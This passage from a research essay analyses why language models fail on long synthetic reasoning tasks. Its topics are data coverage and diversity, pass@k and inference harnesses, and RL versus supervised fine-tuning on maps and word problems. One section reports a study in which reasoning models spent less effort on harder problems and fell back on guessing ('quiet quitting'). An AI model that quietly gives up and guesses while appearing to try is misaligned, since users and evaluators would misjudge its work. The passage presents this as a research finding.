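The results still give a developer reason to try raising coverage before diversity. At 4% coverage, the model scored poorly however much diversity was raised. With only one destination per start, raising coverage increased the success rate from 0.08 to 0.78. Tong and colleagues conclude that coverage limits how well the model can do, and that high coverage can partly make up for low diversity but not the other way round.

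The full set of curves supports this. With at least four destinations per start, success rose steeply until coverage reached about 20% to 25%, then more slowly. From 64% coverage on, it was about 0.90 for all of these destination counts. With one or two destinations per start, success leveled off lower. At middle and high coverage, success grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of destinations per start, so going from 8 to 16 helped about as much as going from 4 to 8 but required twice as many extra questions. Tong and colleagues therefore recommend coverage of at least 32% with 8 to 32 destinations per start.

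When coverage was 8% or less, very high diversity sometimes lowered success. The researchers suggest that a model can memorize the combinations of a few locations if it sees nearly all of them, as someone could learn every sum of 1, 2 and 3 by heart without understanding addition. That seems plausible because a set of 80 locations quickly runs out of new combinations.

### What changed along with coverage

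Path length is unlikely to be a confound, because the check described earlier showed that paths did not get longer as coverage increased. But the number of questions did increase with coverage, and this possible confound is harder to deal with.

The definitions make some such change unavoidable. The number of questions is c|V|d, so if a is the average number of answers per question, then

total examples = c × |V| × d × a.

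Tong and colleagues kept the total roughly constant by reducing a, the number of answers per question, as coverage rose. If coverage rises eightfold and diversity stays the same, a has to fall to an eighth of what it was. Each increase in coverage therefore came with more questions and fewer answers to each, a change that the budget experiment had already shown to improve success by itself. Some of the apparent effect of coverage may come from the number of questions.

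The total can also be kept only roughly constant. The design with 80% coverage and 128 destinations per start has 204,800 questions. The smallest design has 80, so each would need 2,560 different shortest routes to reach the same total, and many trips of 20 steps or fewer don't have that many.

One way around the problem is to compare training sets with the same number of questions. 640 starting locations with one destination each give 640 questions, and so do 80 starting locations with eight destinations each. If the total number of answers is also the same, so is the number of answers per question. The set with 640 starting locations scored 0.47, assuming that the low-diversity entry in the table means one destination per starting location. The set with 80 scored about 0.29 at most, if that figure is the best result at 4% coverage. So covering more starting locations seems to help even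 when the number of questions is equal.

A more lopsided comparison supports the same conclusion. One destination per start gives at most 1,600 questions, because 20% of the map is off limits, but this was enough for a success rate of 0.78. No set with 80 locations seems to have done better than 0.29, even though 64 destinations for each location would give 5,120 questions. Tong and colleagues similarly argue that sets with high coverage and low diversity did better despite having fewer distinct questions. The direction of the coverage effect therefore looks secure, but its exact size at a given diversity is less certain.

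There is no such solution for diversity. At a fixed coverage, d is the number of questions divided by a constant, so no experiment can change one without changing the other.

### Repairing the failure on longer paths

The models' other weakness, the decline on paths of more than 20 steps, persisted even with high coverage and many distinct questions. To find data that would fix it, Tong and colleagues took 30-step paths as the target and added paths of various lengths to the training set. Their strongest model had solved 77% of paths with 21 to 30 steps, and presumably a smaller share of the longest of these.

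Adding paths of slightly more than 30 steps, such as 32 or 34, to the training data raised success on 30-step paths to nearly 90%, although the new paths made up only about 1% of the data. Adding paths of 22 or 24 steps helped only a little, even when they made up 12% of the data. Adding paths of 80 steps lowered success.

This repair is easy and effective, but once the training set includes paths of 32 and 34 steps, a 30-step path no longer tests length scaling. The model only has to interpolate between shorter and longer paths that it has practiced, whereas before the repair it had to extrapolate. Its success at 30 steps is therefore no evidence that it can now handle paths longer than those in its training set. Testing the repaired model on paths of 40 or 50 steps would be a better way to find out.

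The repair shows that the lack of such examples was a cause of the failure at length 30, because adding them made the failures less frequent. It also shows that a model of this size can evidently write out a 30-step shortest path, and that SFT can teach it to do so. The amount of added data does not explain the improvement, since adding twelve times as many paths of 22 or 24 steps helped much less. After training on those shorter paths, the model still had to extrapolate to reach 30 steps, and it still did poorly.

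The harm done by 80-step paths is more puzzling, because they also put length 30 inside the range of training lengths. Added examples seem to help when they are close to the target length, and extending the range past it does not seem to be enough.

Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, had found a similar repair for arithmetic. They trained small transformers to multiply numbers of up to five digits by numbers of up to three digits, and the models failed when the first number was longer. Changing how the positions of the digits were encoded had let models trained on 5-digit addition add 15-digit numbers, but it did not work for multiplication. Replacing 50 of the 5,000 training examples with 35-digit ones did work, and the models could then multiply 35-digit numbers by three-digit numbers. As before, the replacements made up 1% of the data,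 and the models had already seen the length on which they were tested.

The figure of 50 counts the long numbers, but the models saw each of them many times with newly drawn three-digit multipliers, so they trained on more than 50 long examples. Still, Jelassi and colleagues point out that even 500 long examples would be far too few to teach multiplication at these lengths from scratch. The models must have learned most of the skill from the short examples, and the long ones helped them apply it at the new length. The same is probably true of the 32-step and 34-step paths.

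The timing of the long examples also mattered. When Jelassi and colleagues trained models on short numbers first and long ones afterwards, the models needed many more long examples and lost the ability to handle short ones. A model trained with 500 long examples of varied length mixed in from the start could handle every length from 6 to 35 digits. Mixing in varied lengths is more useful than adding a single length, but a developer still has to know in advance how long the problems will get.

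### A little exposure in pretraining

Data from an earlier stage of training can determine whether a later stage works. Zhang and colleagues showed this with their word problems by keeping the RL stage fixed and varying only the pretraining data. In every run, RL used about 200,000 problems with 2 to 20 operations, half set in zoos and half in schools. The pretraining data was the lopsided mix described earlier, in which two-operation school problems made up 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% and zoo problems made up the rest.

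When school problems made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data, the models still failed to carry their skills over to schools after RL. At 1%, they succeeded, even on school problems with 20 operations. Success was measured by pass@128 under the strict checker. The reward during RL showed no real improvement at 0.1% but rose clearly at 1% and 10%.

The early exposure to school problems is a cause of the later success. Lack of practice during RL cannot explain the difference, because all the models worked on about 100,000 school problems at that stage. A shortage of zoo problems can't explain it either, because raising the share of school problems from 0.1% to 1% lowers the share of zoo problems only from 99.9% to 99%. One likely reason early exposure helps is that RL has nothing to reward until a model sometimes gets a school problem right by itself.

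The 1% result does not establish a general threshold. One percent of 10 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, a substantial amount of data, and Zhang and colleagues tested nothing between 0.1% and 1%. The kind of exposure also matters. In another experiment, school problems made up only 0.1% of pretraining but ranged from 2 to 20 operations. Those models did well on school problems after RL, even when RL used only zoo problems.

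A 1% share is not always enough for transfer. Zhang and colleagues also fixed the pretraining data at 1% two-operation school problems and varied the share of school problems in the RL data. Shares of 0% and 1% produced little transfer. At 10%, or about 20,000 problems, pass@128 on school problems rose by more than 76 points, and larger shares added little more.

The effect of one kind of data depends on how much of the other the model gets, as with coverage and diversity. Suppose a model's pretraining included only two-operation school problems, its RL used only zoo problems, and it fails on harder school problems. A developer could add school problems to the RL stage or harder school problems to pretraining. Either change would probably help, so it would be arbitrary to attribute the failure to the lack of just one.

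## Varying how answers are drawn from the trained model

The same trained model can fail a question under one inference strategy and solve it under another. Researchers comparing training methods therefore need to know how much of each score comes from the strategy. Otherwise, a model that learned a skill but rarely shows it in its first answer looks the same as one that never learned it. Tong and colleagues examined whether models were unable to find paths longer than those in training, or had the ability but didn't show it in a single best guess.

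### One model, several scores

A language model writes one token at a time, first giving every possible next token a probability. The inference strategy is the method for using those probabilities to choose an answer. Suppose a map model starts a trip by giving east a probability of 60% and south 40%. After south it always writes the same shortest route, and after east it always writes the same detour.

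Greedy decoding repeatedly adds the most probable next token until the answer is complete. Here it always goes east, so the model never solves this question.

Sampling picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and a setting called temperature makes the choice more or less random. In this example, 40% of samples are correct. Majority voting draws several samples and returns the most common complete answer. With ten samples and a coin toss to settle ties, it returns the correct route about 27% of the time. That is better than greedy decoding but worse than drawing a single sample, because the detour is the more common answer.

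Selection by a known objective also draws several samples but returns the one that does best on some measure, such as having the fewest steps. The chance that all ten samples go east is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%, so taking the shortest of ten succeeds 99.4% of the time. The same model's success rate on this question ranges from zero to 99.4%, depending on the strategy.

Voting has a further weakness on maps, where a question can have many correct answers. Suppose a model writes each of three shortest routes in 20% of its samples and a single detour in the other 40%. Then 60% of its samples are correct, but the detour wins the vote. Voting on the length of the route, then returning any route of the winning length, would avoid this. Exam problems with a single number as the answer don't split the vote this way, so a poor result from voting on maps is weak evidence of how well voting works in mathematics.

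### What pass@k measures

For pass@k, the checker has to accept at least one of k samples. If each sample is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

For a problem that a model solves in 2% of its samples, this gives:

| Samples (k) | Calculation | pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − 0.98 | 2% |
| 10 | 1 − 0.98^10 | about 18% |
| 128 | 1 − 0.98^128 | about 92% |

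The number of samples, k, can therefore determine whether a model counts as able to do a task. If a researcher requires a success rate of at least 50%, this model fails with 34 samples and passes with 35.

An average over many problems can also hide a large difference between models. Suppose one model has a 2% chance of solving each of 100 problems, while another always solves two of them and never the rest. Both have an average pass@1 of 2%. At k = 128, the first model's average pass@k rises to about 92%, while the second's stays at 2%. Reporting pass@k for several values of k would reveal the difference.

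But a model that guesses among 50 equally likely answers also succeeds 2% of the time, and it too would reach 92% at k = 128. Guessing scores even higher when there are fewer possible answers. In the Mano task, where the answer is a remainder after division by 23, random guessing would score 99.7% at k = 128. On a yes/no question, it would score 99.9% with only ten samples. If a model does no better than a guesser given the same number of attempts, its score at high k reflects only luck, so the researcher also needs to calculate the guesser's score. The strict checker that Zhang and colleagues used for their word problems largely avoids this problem by grading every step.

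Relying on pass@k also assumes there is a way to recognize the correct answer. A score of 92% may be of little use to a user who has 128 answers and no way to check them.

### Ten samples on longer paths

Tong and colleagues compared greedy decoding with a vote among ten samples and with the shortest of ten, all sampled at the same temperature. They tested each strategy on paths of different lengths, for models trained with SFT and with RL. The stronger strategies raised success, especially taking the shortest of ten, but success still fell with path length in much the same way.

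On this task, no way of choosing among the ten samples can do better than taking the shortest route, provided that the program ignores routes that break the rules. A correct answer is a shortest legal route, so if any of the ten samples is correct, the program will return a correct answer. Its success rate is then equal to pass@10.

The remaining failures also suggest that the strongest model solves some long paths easily and almost never solves others. It found a shortest route for 53% of paths with 31 to 40 steps. If each of these paths had a 53% chance of success in every sample, ten samples would solve 99.9% of them and the decline would almost disappear, but it remained. The chance in a random sample may differ somewhat from 53%, but probably not by enough to explain this.

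Lucky guessing probably contributed little. Before fine-tuning, the model's shortest-path rate was 0.00. Even if rounding hid a rate of 0.5%, ten attempts would raise it to only about 5%. This is a rough lower limit on what guessing could achieve, because a fine-tuned model that had learned only to head toward the destination would guess better.

The inference strategy causes some of the failures, but it does not seem to be the main reason that success falls with length. This conclusion holds only for the strategies that Tong and colleagues tried, which used at most ten samples, no written reasoning and no search.

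Ten samples are too few to distinguish a path the model never solves from one it solves 2% of the time, because pass@10 for the second path is only about 18%. The difference would be clear with 128 samples or more. If success on long paths kept rising with the number of samples, k, well above what guessing could achieve, the model would have more ability than ten samples show.

A search could also help. It would keep several unfinished routes, extend each by a step, drop the least promising and go back when a route turned out badly. This might repair an early mistake that could otherwise spoil a long route. However, a search program with access to the map can find the shortest path without any language model. A fair test would therefore run the same search with the model from before fine-tuning and credit the fine-tuned model only with the improvement.

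A third possibility is to try many halfway points, have the model solve the two shorter trips for each one, and keep the shortest combination. If this worked, it would suggest that the model can solve the parts but fails to combine them in a single pass. Written reasoning is harder to test because these models have learned to write only moves. Teaching them to reason in words would change the training as well as how answers are drawn.

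### The software around a current model

Drawing answers from a commercial model involves the software around it, often called a harness, which controls what the model sees and remembers between steps. The harness can greatly change a model's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar two-dimensional games without instructions. A model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

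ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, lists a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in its *Results* (November 2026). The model used a harness adapted to OpenAI's models. With the standard harness it scored 70.3%, as Faisal reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon fell further, from 97.5% to 49.8%. The gap between the two models was therefore 2.5 points with adapted harnesses and 20.5 points with the standard one.

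ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how the setups differ for a slightly earlier model. In the standard setup, the model must choose which notes to carry forward. The adapted one also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Across six settings for how much the model reasons, GPT-6 Astra's scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard setup but only from 96.7% to 99.9% in the adapted one, so a researcher who tested only the adapted setup would conclude that reasoning effort hardly matters.

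OpenAI had already investigated why an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored low on these games. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI traced much of the problem to two features of the standard harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time, and it cut off the oldest part of the history once the text passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the old history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. The model did not change, so the harness was a cause of the low score. But the 25-point gain combines both changes, and OpenAI would have to report a score for each change alone to separate their effects.

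Other researchers got much higher scores from the same model on the same games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, reached 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol by having it write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened and use it to plan. Part of this score comes from using the game scores to choose between runs. When a game scored below 80 at first, the researchers reran it with more reasoning effort and kept the higher score. The model can't see its score while it plays, so this selection used information the model didn't have.

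Such differences make it easy to misread progress between models. With the standard harness, GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% and GPT-6 scored 62.7%, a gain of about 55 points. ARC Prize lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, but that score comes from the adapted harness, and comparing it with GPT-5.6's 7.78% makes the gain look like 92 points.

ARC Prize now reports scores from both setups because the standard one compares models under the same conditions, while the adapted one measures what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. Comparing the two scores is more useful for explaining a failure than looking at either alone. If a model fails only in the standard setup, it can evidently work out the game but has trouble keeping track of what it has learned.

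### Less effort on harder problems

Researchers can limit how many tokens a reasoning model uses, but within that limit the model determines how long it reasons, and this can change with the difficulty of the problem. *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with artificial grammars, which are sets of rules for replacing one symbol with others until only words are left. The model is given a grammar and a string of made-up words, and has to say whether the rules can produce the string. The grammars had up to 500 rules of the main type and the strings had up to 50 words, so the researchers could adjust the difficulty by changing the size of the grammar or the length of the string.

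Standard methods for this task take time proportional to the number of rules times the cube of the string's length, so doubling the length takes about eight times as much work. But as the strings got longer, the models' token use rose only at first, peaked at about 10% of the token limit and then fell. This happened with OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini as well as with its GPT-4.1 models. Accuracy fell toward 50%, the level of guessing, on the longest strings and largest grammars. The best model, o3, averaged 70.4% overall.

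Petty and colleagues could read the GPT-4.1 models' reasoning, and they used GPT-5 to classify it. On short strings, the models often tried to derive the string from the rules. On longer ones, they relied increasingly on superficial features, such as the string's length. The drop in tokens came at about the same point. OpenAI hides the full reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, but Petty and colleagues infer from the token counts that these models also began to guess, which they call "quiet quitting". The inference is reasonable, since a valid shortcut could also save tokens but would not push accuracy down toward chance.

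It is less clear that the reduced effort caused the errors. Longer strings are harder, and the models also reasoned less about them, so either the difficulty or the reduced effort could explain the errors. The models might have failed even if they had kept going, because a long derivation gives more opportunities for mistakes. To separate these explanations, a researcher could take strings of one length, make the model continue with the rule-based method on half of them, and compare the error rates. The models date from spring 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

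Reduced effort of this kind can't explain why the shortest-path models decline with length, because they write only the moves.

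## Varying the training method: two environments that disagree about reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues built their word problems to test whether RL gives a model new abilities or only strengthens those it already has. Tong and colleagues used their maps to ask the same question. RL let models solve word problems they had barely been able to solve before, but on the maps it never did better than the best SFT model. Both groups generated all of their training data and used nearly the same RL algorithm, so the disagreement probably comes from how they set up the comparison.

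### Learning from a group of answers

Both algorithms are versions of GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes several answers to each training problem, and a checker gives each answer a reward r, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then compares each answer with the rest of its group by calculating an advantage,

A = (r − μ) / σ,

where μ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If one answer in four is correct, it gets an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong answer gets about −0.58. Tong and colleagues used a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out the division by σ.

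If all the answers in a group are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. For a model that solves a problem with probability p, the chance that G independent answers include both correct and wrong ones is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

With six answers, this chance is about 97% when p is 50%, 11% when p is 2% or 98%, and 0.6% when p is 0.1%. A model therefore learns little from this kind of RL on problems that are far too hard or already easy.

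For the same reason, RL on the maps could not start directly after pretraining. The pretrained model found virtually no shortest paths, so it would have received virtually no rewards. Tong and colleagues gave it some SFT first.

### RL on the maps

For the tests on new maps, Tong and colleagues took copies of the model between 6% and 80% of the way through SFT and ran RL from each copy on the remaining training data. The model wrote 4, 8 or 16 answers per question, and only a shortest path earned a reward. After one pass through the remaining data, the models that had switched to RL early did poorly. Further passes closed the gap, so RL taught them a good deal, but no RL model beat a model that had finished SFT.

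To test longer paths, they trained a model with SFT for one epoch, or one pass through the training data, then ran RL for up to 20 epochs with eight answers per question. They also extended SFT by the same number of epochs. SFT improved at first, then overfitted and got much worse. RL stayed stable but never exceeded the best SFT result. Someone who compared only the final models might have concluded that RL was better at long paths, so the comparison depends on which SFT model serves as the baseline.

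The RL model also did worse than the SFT model when each had ten attempts. The shortest of the RL model's ten routes only about matched the SFT model's result with greedy decoding, and the SFT model did much better with ten attempts. Taking the shortest of ten routes amounts to pass@10 on the maps, so the RL model could find fewer paths. Tong and colleagues suggest that RL may have narrowed the range of routes the model tries.

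The mix of mistakes hardly changed. In 49% of the SFT model's failures on paths of 40 to 50 steps, the route never reached the destination. In 45% it reached the destination but was too long, and in 6% it included an illegal move. For the RL model, the figures were 50%, 43% and 7%.

Tong and colleagues argue that RL helps most when good answers are hard to produce but easy to check. A program can calculate shortest paths exactly, so SFT can train a model on perfect answers, while with RL the model has to find them by trial and error. They expect RL to be more useful when the training data are noisy and SFT is likely to overfit.

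### RL on the word problems

Zhang and colleagues started RL from a model pretrained on problems with 2 to 10 operations. Each RL run used about 200,000 problems from one of four ranges: 7 to 10, 9 to 12, 11 to 14, or 17 to 20 operations. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL on any of the four ranges raised pass@1 but not pass@128, so the models became more reliable at problems they could already solve.

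RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations had a much larger effect. It raised pass@128 by 42.0 points on that range and by 25.8 points on problems with 15 to 20 operations, while the score on 2 to 10 operations fell by only 0.4 points. The gain on 15 to 20 operations is the most striking, because neither pretraining nor RL included problems that long.

RL on problems with 17 to 20 operations did not work. The reward stayed at about zero throughout training, as the group calculation predicts for problems that a model almost never solves. Zhang and colleagues call the useful range of difficulty the model's "edge of competence" and recommend training on problems that the model fails on the first try but sometimes solves when given many tries. They suggest that developers look for this range again as the model improves.

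The effect of RL also depended on pretraining. As the share of pretraining problems with 8 to 10 operations, the hardest included, rose from 0.1% to 50%, the gain from RL on problems with 15 to 20 operations grew from 5.9 to 25.8 points. As with the 1% of school problems, RL needed some relevant examples in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues expect the benefit of RL to shrink once pretraining covers the skills fully, but on the longest problems the gain was largest at the highest share they tested.

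### Mid-training and equal compute

These gains are relative to a model that received no further training, so they could come from RL itself or from any kind of practice on harder problems. To compare RL with another kind of practice, Zhang and colleagues divided a fixed compute budget between RL and mid-training on harder problems with worked solutions. RL received 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the budget.

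On problems with 11 to 14 operations, the models that spent 20% of the budget on RL had the best pass@1, ahead of those that spent most or all of it on RL. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, 80% RL gave the best pass@1. Mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on these longer problems, which is the headline result, but with larger budgets RL alone had the highest pass@128. Next-token training on correct solutions therefore did well on the problem lengths it covered, and RL had the advantage on longer problems.

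Such a comparison needs a way to convert RL into an equivalent amount of ordinary training. Running a model with P parameters takes about 2P arithmetic operations per token, and learning from the result takes another 4P, so next-token training costs 6P per token. RL costs 2P to write each token, 2P to run a frozen reference copy that limits how far the model drifts, and 6P to update the model. The total is 10P, or 5/3 of the cost of ordinary training. For N problems with r answers each and L tokens per answer, including the problem text, the equivalent number of training tokens is

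T = 5/3 × N × r × L.

The main text compares mid-training on 1 billion tokens with 100 RL steps of 1,024 problems each. With six answers per problem and 2,048 tokens per answer, the formula gives

5/3 × 102,400 × 6 × 2,048 ≈ 2.1 billion tokens.

This is about twice the stated budget. The appendix agrees with the formula, pairing 100 steps with 2.10 billion tokens and 50 steps with 1.05 billion. Either the main text gives the wrong number of steps or tokens, or RL used twice as much compute as mid-training by the formula's count. The appendix's formula for the number of mid-training steps mistakenly counts the sequence length twice. It would give about one step for the 1.05-billion-token run, while the accompanying list of settings has the correct figure of 2,000.

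The formula may also err in the other direction, by overstating how many tokens RL processed. It uses the maximum of 2,048 tokens, 1,024 for the problem and 1,024 for the solution, but solutions in the RL runs averaged only about 250 to 330 tokens. Even if every problem used its full allowance, 100 steps would process the equivalent of at most 1.4 billion tokens. If problems were about as long as solutions, the figure would be about 0.6 billion. The comparison may therefore have been closer to equal than the formula suggests, unless the software padded every answer to full length. Counting the tokens each method actually processed would remove this uncertainty.

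Methods given equal compute can also train on different amounts of data. By the formula, one RL problem with six answers uses as much compute as ten mid-training problems of the same length. A developer deciding how to use a compute budget needs the comparison at equal compute. To find out whether the learning method itself caused a difference, a researcher should also compare the methods on the same problems. Tong and colleagues came closer to this by training SFT and RL for the same number of epochs. By the same formula, RL with eight answers per question used more than ten times as much compute as SFT, which makes its failure to outperform SFT more convincing.

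### Rewarding correct steps

To avoid rewarding shortcuts, Zhang and colleagues also used their step-level checker during RL. They tried a mixed reward,

R = α × (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) + (1 − α) × process accuracy,

where process accuracy is the share of required steps that the model gets right. Suppose α is 0.2 and a solution has eight of nine steps right but the wrong answer. It earns 0.71 instead of nothing. A correct answer with only half the steps right earns 0.6 instead of 1.

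After RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, this mixture raised pass@1 on 15 to 20 operations from 5.6% to 9.9%, and pass@128 from 23.2% to 27.7%. A stricter reward, which gave credit for the answer only if every step was correct, raised pass@1 to 9.7%. Models trained with step rewards also left out fewer steps and made fewer mistakes about which quantities depend on which.

Part of this gain may come from a closer match between the reward and the test, since a solution passes the test only if every step is correct. Rewarding only the final answer does not encourage a model to write down steps it can reach the answer without. Scoring the same solutions by their final answers alone would show how much of the gain remains.

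### Comparing the designs

The two environments differ in several ways at once:

| | Maps | Word problems |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Best SFT model | Pretrained model, or mid-training at equal compute |
| Correct solutions | Available, used for SFT | Available, used in pretraining and mid-training |
| RL problems | Up to 20 steps, as in SFT | Four ranges, from familiar to far too hard |
| Written steps | None | Every step |
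| Measure | One answer, or the best of ten | pass@1 to pass@128, with every step correct |

Much of the disagreement comes from using different baselines. On the maps, RL greatly improved the models that had received little SFT, so comparing it with the starting model would have made RL look good there too. On the word problems, mid-training is similar to SFT, and it did as well as RL or better on problems with 11 to 14 operations. The difference in baselines doesn't explain RL's advantage on problems with 15 to 20 operations.

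The choice of RL problems could explain that. On the maps, RL never included paths longer than 20 steps, so the models got no practice at the edge of their competence. The closest match among the word problems is RL on problems with 7 to 10 operations, which Zhang and colleagues also found too easy to add new abilities.

The measure is less likely to explain the different results, because RL did worse than SFT on the maps even with ten attempts. Correct solutions are equally available in both environments, since both generators can produce them.

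A third environment supports the explanation based on RL problems. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, used arithmetic with 11 numbers relabeled as arbitrary symbols, so that a pretrained model could not rely on familiar sums. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on problems with 2 to 5 steps. One model learned to work backward from a result to an unknown starting number, and it solved 38.9% of such problems with 6 to 9 steps. RL on problems with 2 to 5 steps lowered its accuracy to 25.6%, while RL on problems with 6 to 9 steps raised it to 96.0%. The difficulty of the RL problems therefore affected accuracy. But the comparison includes no model that received SFT on problems with 6 to 9 steps, so it does not show that RL was necessary.

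Other results suggest that the range of the RL problems is not the whole explanation. In He, Li and colleagues (2026), *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Qwen3-4B-Instruct learned to carry out operations on lists, trees and other data structures. Training covered lengths of 5 to 10, and tests went up to 30. SFT on worked solutions generated by a program did well within the training range but fell sharply beyond it, while RL held up better. SFT had done better on the maps, although there too it used correct solutions and RL did not include longer problems.

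RL can beat SFT even without longer problems. In *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, Chen, Chen and Lu (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 3,500 synthetic questions about cause and effect. After a short initial round of SFT, the model scored 51.0% on an existing benchmark with the same kinds of question. From that starting point, further SFT raised the score to 70.2%, while GRPO raised it to 93.5%. Both runs made three passes through the questions, but GRPO generates several answers to each one, so it probably used considerably more compute.

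The models in these last two studies wrote out their reasoning and had been pretrained extensively on ordinary text. Either could explain why RL did better than it did on the maps. Pretraining could matter because RL may let a pretrained model improve its own way of working, while SFT makes it copy someone else's. The models trained on the word problems also wrote out their reasoning but had never seen ordinary text, and RL still had an advantage on the longest problems. This suggests that written reasoning is the explanation, but the evidence is weak because the RL problems differed as well.

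### Learning to combine skills

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen et al., 2025) gives some of the strongest evidence that RL can teach a model something new. The basic skills in its experiments are functions that transform strings. For example, if f reverses a string and g doubles the last letter, g(f(abc)) is cbaa. After RL, a model that already knew the individual functions could combine them in ways it had not seen, including combinations of more than two. This ability also transferred to a different task whose basic skills the model already knew. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results.

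Krishnamurthy and colleagues, by contrast, found that RL on problems made by joining three to five arithmetic problems helped only if SFT had already included examples that joined two. Without those examples, the model didn't improve, even though it could solve each part separately. The two findings may be compatible, because Yuan and colleagues started RL with combinations of two functions. A model that has never joined two parts may fail at three so consistently that it receives no reward.

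Training models on separate skills often doesn't teach them to combine those skills. He et al. found that RL on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, gave little or no improvement on sequences of operations, while RL on sequences improved performance on both. *OMEGA* (2025) reports the same weakness in mathematics, where models often exceeded 69% accuracy on each of two skills but usually failed when a problem required both.

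Training on short combinations, however, does seem to prepare models for longer ones. In *Composition-RL* (2026), adding chains of two problems to RL raised accuracy on chains of three from 40.3% to 69.4% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58.5% to 78.4% for a 30-billion-parameter one. The shape of a combination also matters. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied a game in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. The skills learned through RL generalized to more numbers and to unfamiliar forms of expression, but expressions with most of the operations on the right-hand side remained difficult.

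These findings don't explain the poor result on the maps, because every path of several steps already combines several moves.

### The same dispute about real models

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RL on ordinary benchmarks. The RL models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, with 128 attempts per problem, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems before RL than after it. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this, because when Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to 25 very hard problems it had solved at least once, they found valid reasoning for 24 of them. They conclude that RL made models better at finding solutions they could already reach,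 while training on a stronger model's solutions could add new ones.

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *ProRL*. After much longer RL training, their models used strategies that the original models did not find even with extensive sampling.

Zhang and colleagues argue that both can be right, because pretraining covers standard mathematics and coding well but some of the tasks in the more favorable studies poorly. This explanation fits their results, but outsiders cannot check it without knowing the pretraining data. Leakage may also have helped the original models in the comparison by Yue and colleagues, which included Qwen2.5 models and MATH-500. A model that has memorized a solution may need many attempts to reproduce it, and the solution would still pass a check of its reasoning. But leakage in one benchmark would not explain why the same pattern appeared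 in coding and visual problems.

Knowing the pretraining data makes it easier to tell what is new after reinforcement learning. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a model from scratch to shorten strings by fixed rules. If the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", the model can reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". The harder problems needed more steps than fit in the 256-token limit.

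On the two hardest of five levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After RL with GRPO, the model could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts, because it had learned shortcuts such as going directly from "bae" to "a". Fine-tuning on the model's own successful answers improved the model faster at first, but the gains then leveled off. Fine-tuning trains the model to copy everything in a successful answer, including invalid steps, while GRPO also trains it on failed answers.

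The same thing happened on a smaller scale when Qwen3-4B had to simplify logic circuits. At four levels beyond the token limit, the model trained with RL solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems per level within 16 attempts. Before RL, the model rarely solved any of these problems, even in 1,024 attempts.

This is good evidence that RL can produce solutions that were not practically available before. But the token limit made the problems hard, and the pretrained model might have solved some of them step by step with more space. RL may have taught it to write shorter solutions more than to solve new kinds of problem. The experiment also did not test SFT on correct shortcuts, which a program that knows the rules could generate. If a model trained on them did equally well, the result would agree with the one on the maps.

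### An experiment that could decide

The map environment could test the remaining explanations. A researcher would train four new models from the best SFT model. Two would train on extra questions with paths of up to 20 steps, one with SFT and the other with RL. The other two would train on questions with paths of 21 to 30 steps, again one with each method. All four would then try paths of 31 to 40 steps, which none had practiced, with one attempt and with 128. The researcher would run each version with several random seeds, use separate validation questions to pick the best checkpoint, and compare the methods at equal numbers of questions and at equal compute.

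If both methods improved on the longer questions by about the same amount, the harder practice would explain the gain, and RL would add nothing. This seems the most likely outcome, given how much a few slightly longer paths helped SFT. If RL outperformed SFT only on the longer questions, the results of Tong and colleagues would reflect their choice of RL problems. If RL still did worse, written steps would become the leading explanation, and the researcher could repeat the experiment with models that write down their location after every move.

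The RL questions would need to be chosen carefully, because the map model seems to solve some long paths almost every time and others almost never. Questions that it solves in only some of its attempts would give RL a fair chance, as long as SFT used the same ones.

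## From a failure rate to a cause

The map models still failed on long paths when Tong and colleagues drew more samples or used RL. The success rates alone don't show why, and they consider two explanations. In the first, which they call hardness accumulation, the model makes occasional mistakes on short paths, and a longer path is more likely to include a stretch it can't solve. In the second, recursive instability, the model can solve each stretch but can't reliably combine the solutions into one long answer. The difference matters to developers because more practice on short paths should help in the first case but would probably do little in the second.

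### Splitting the long paths

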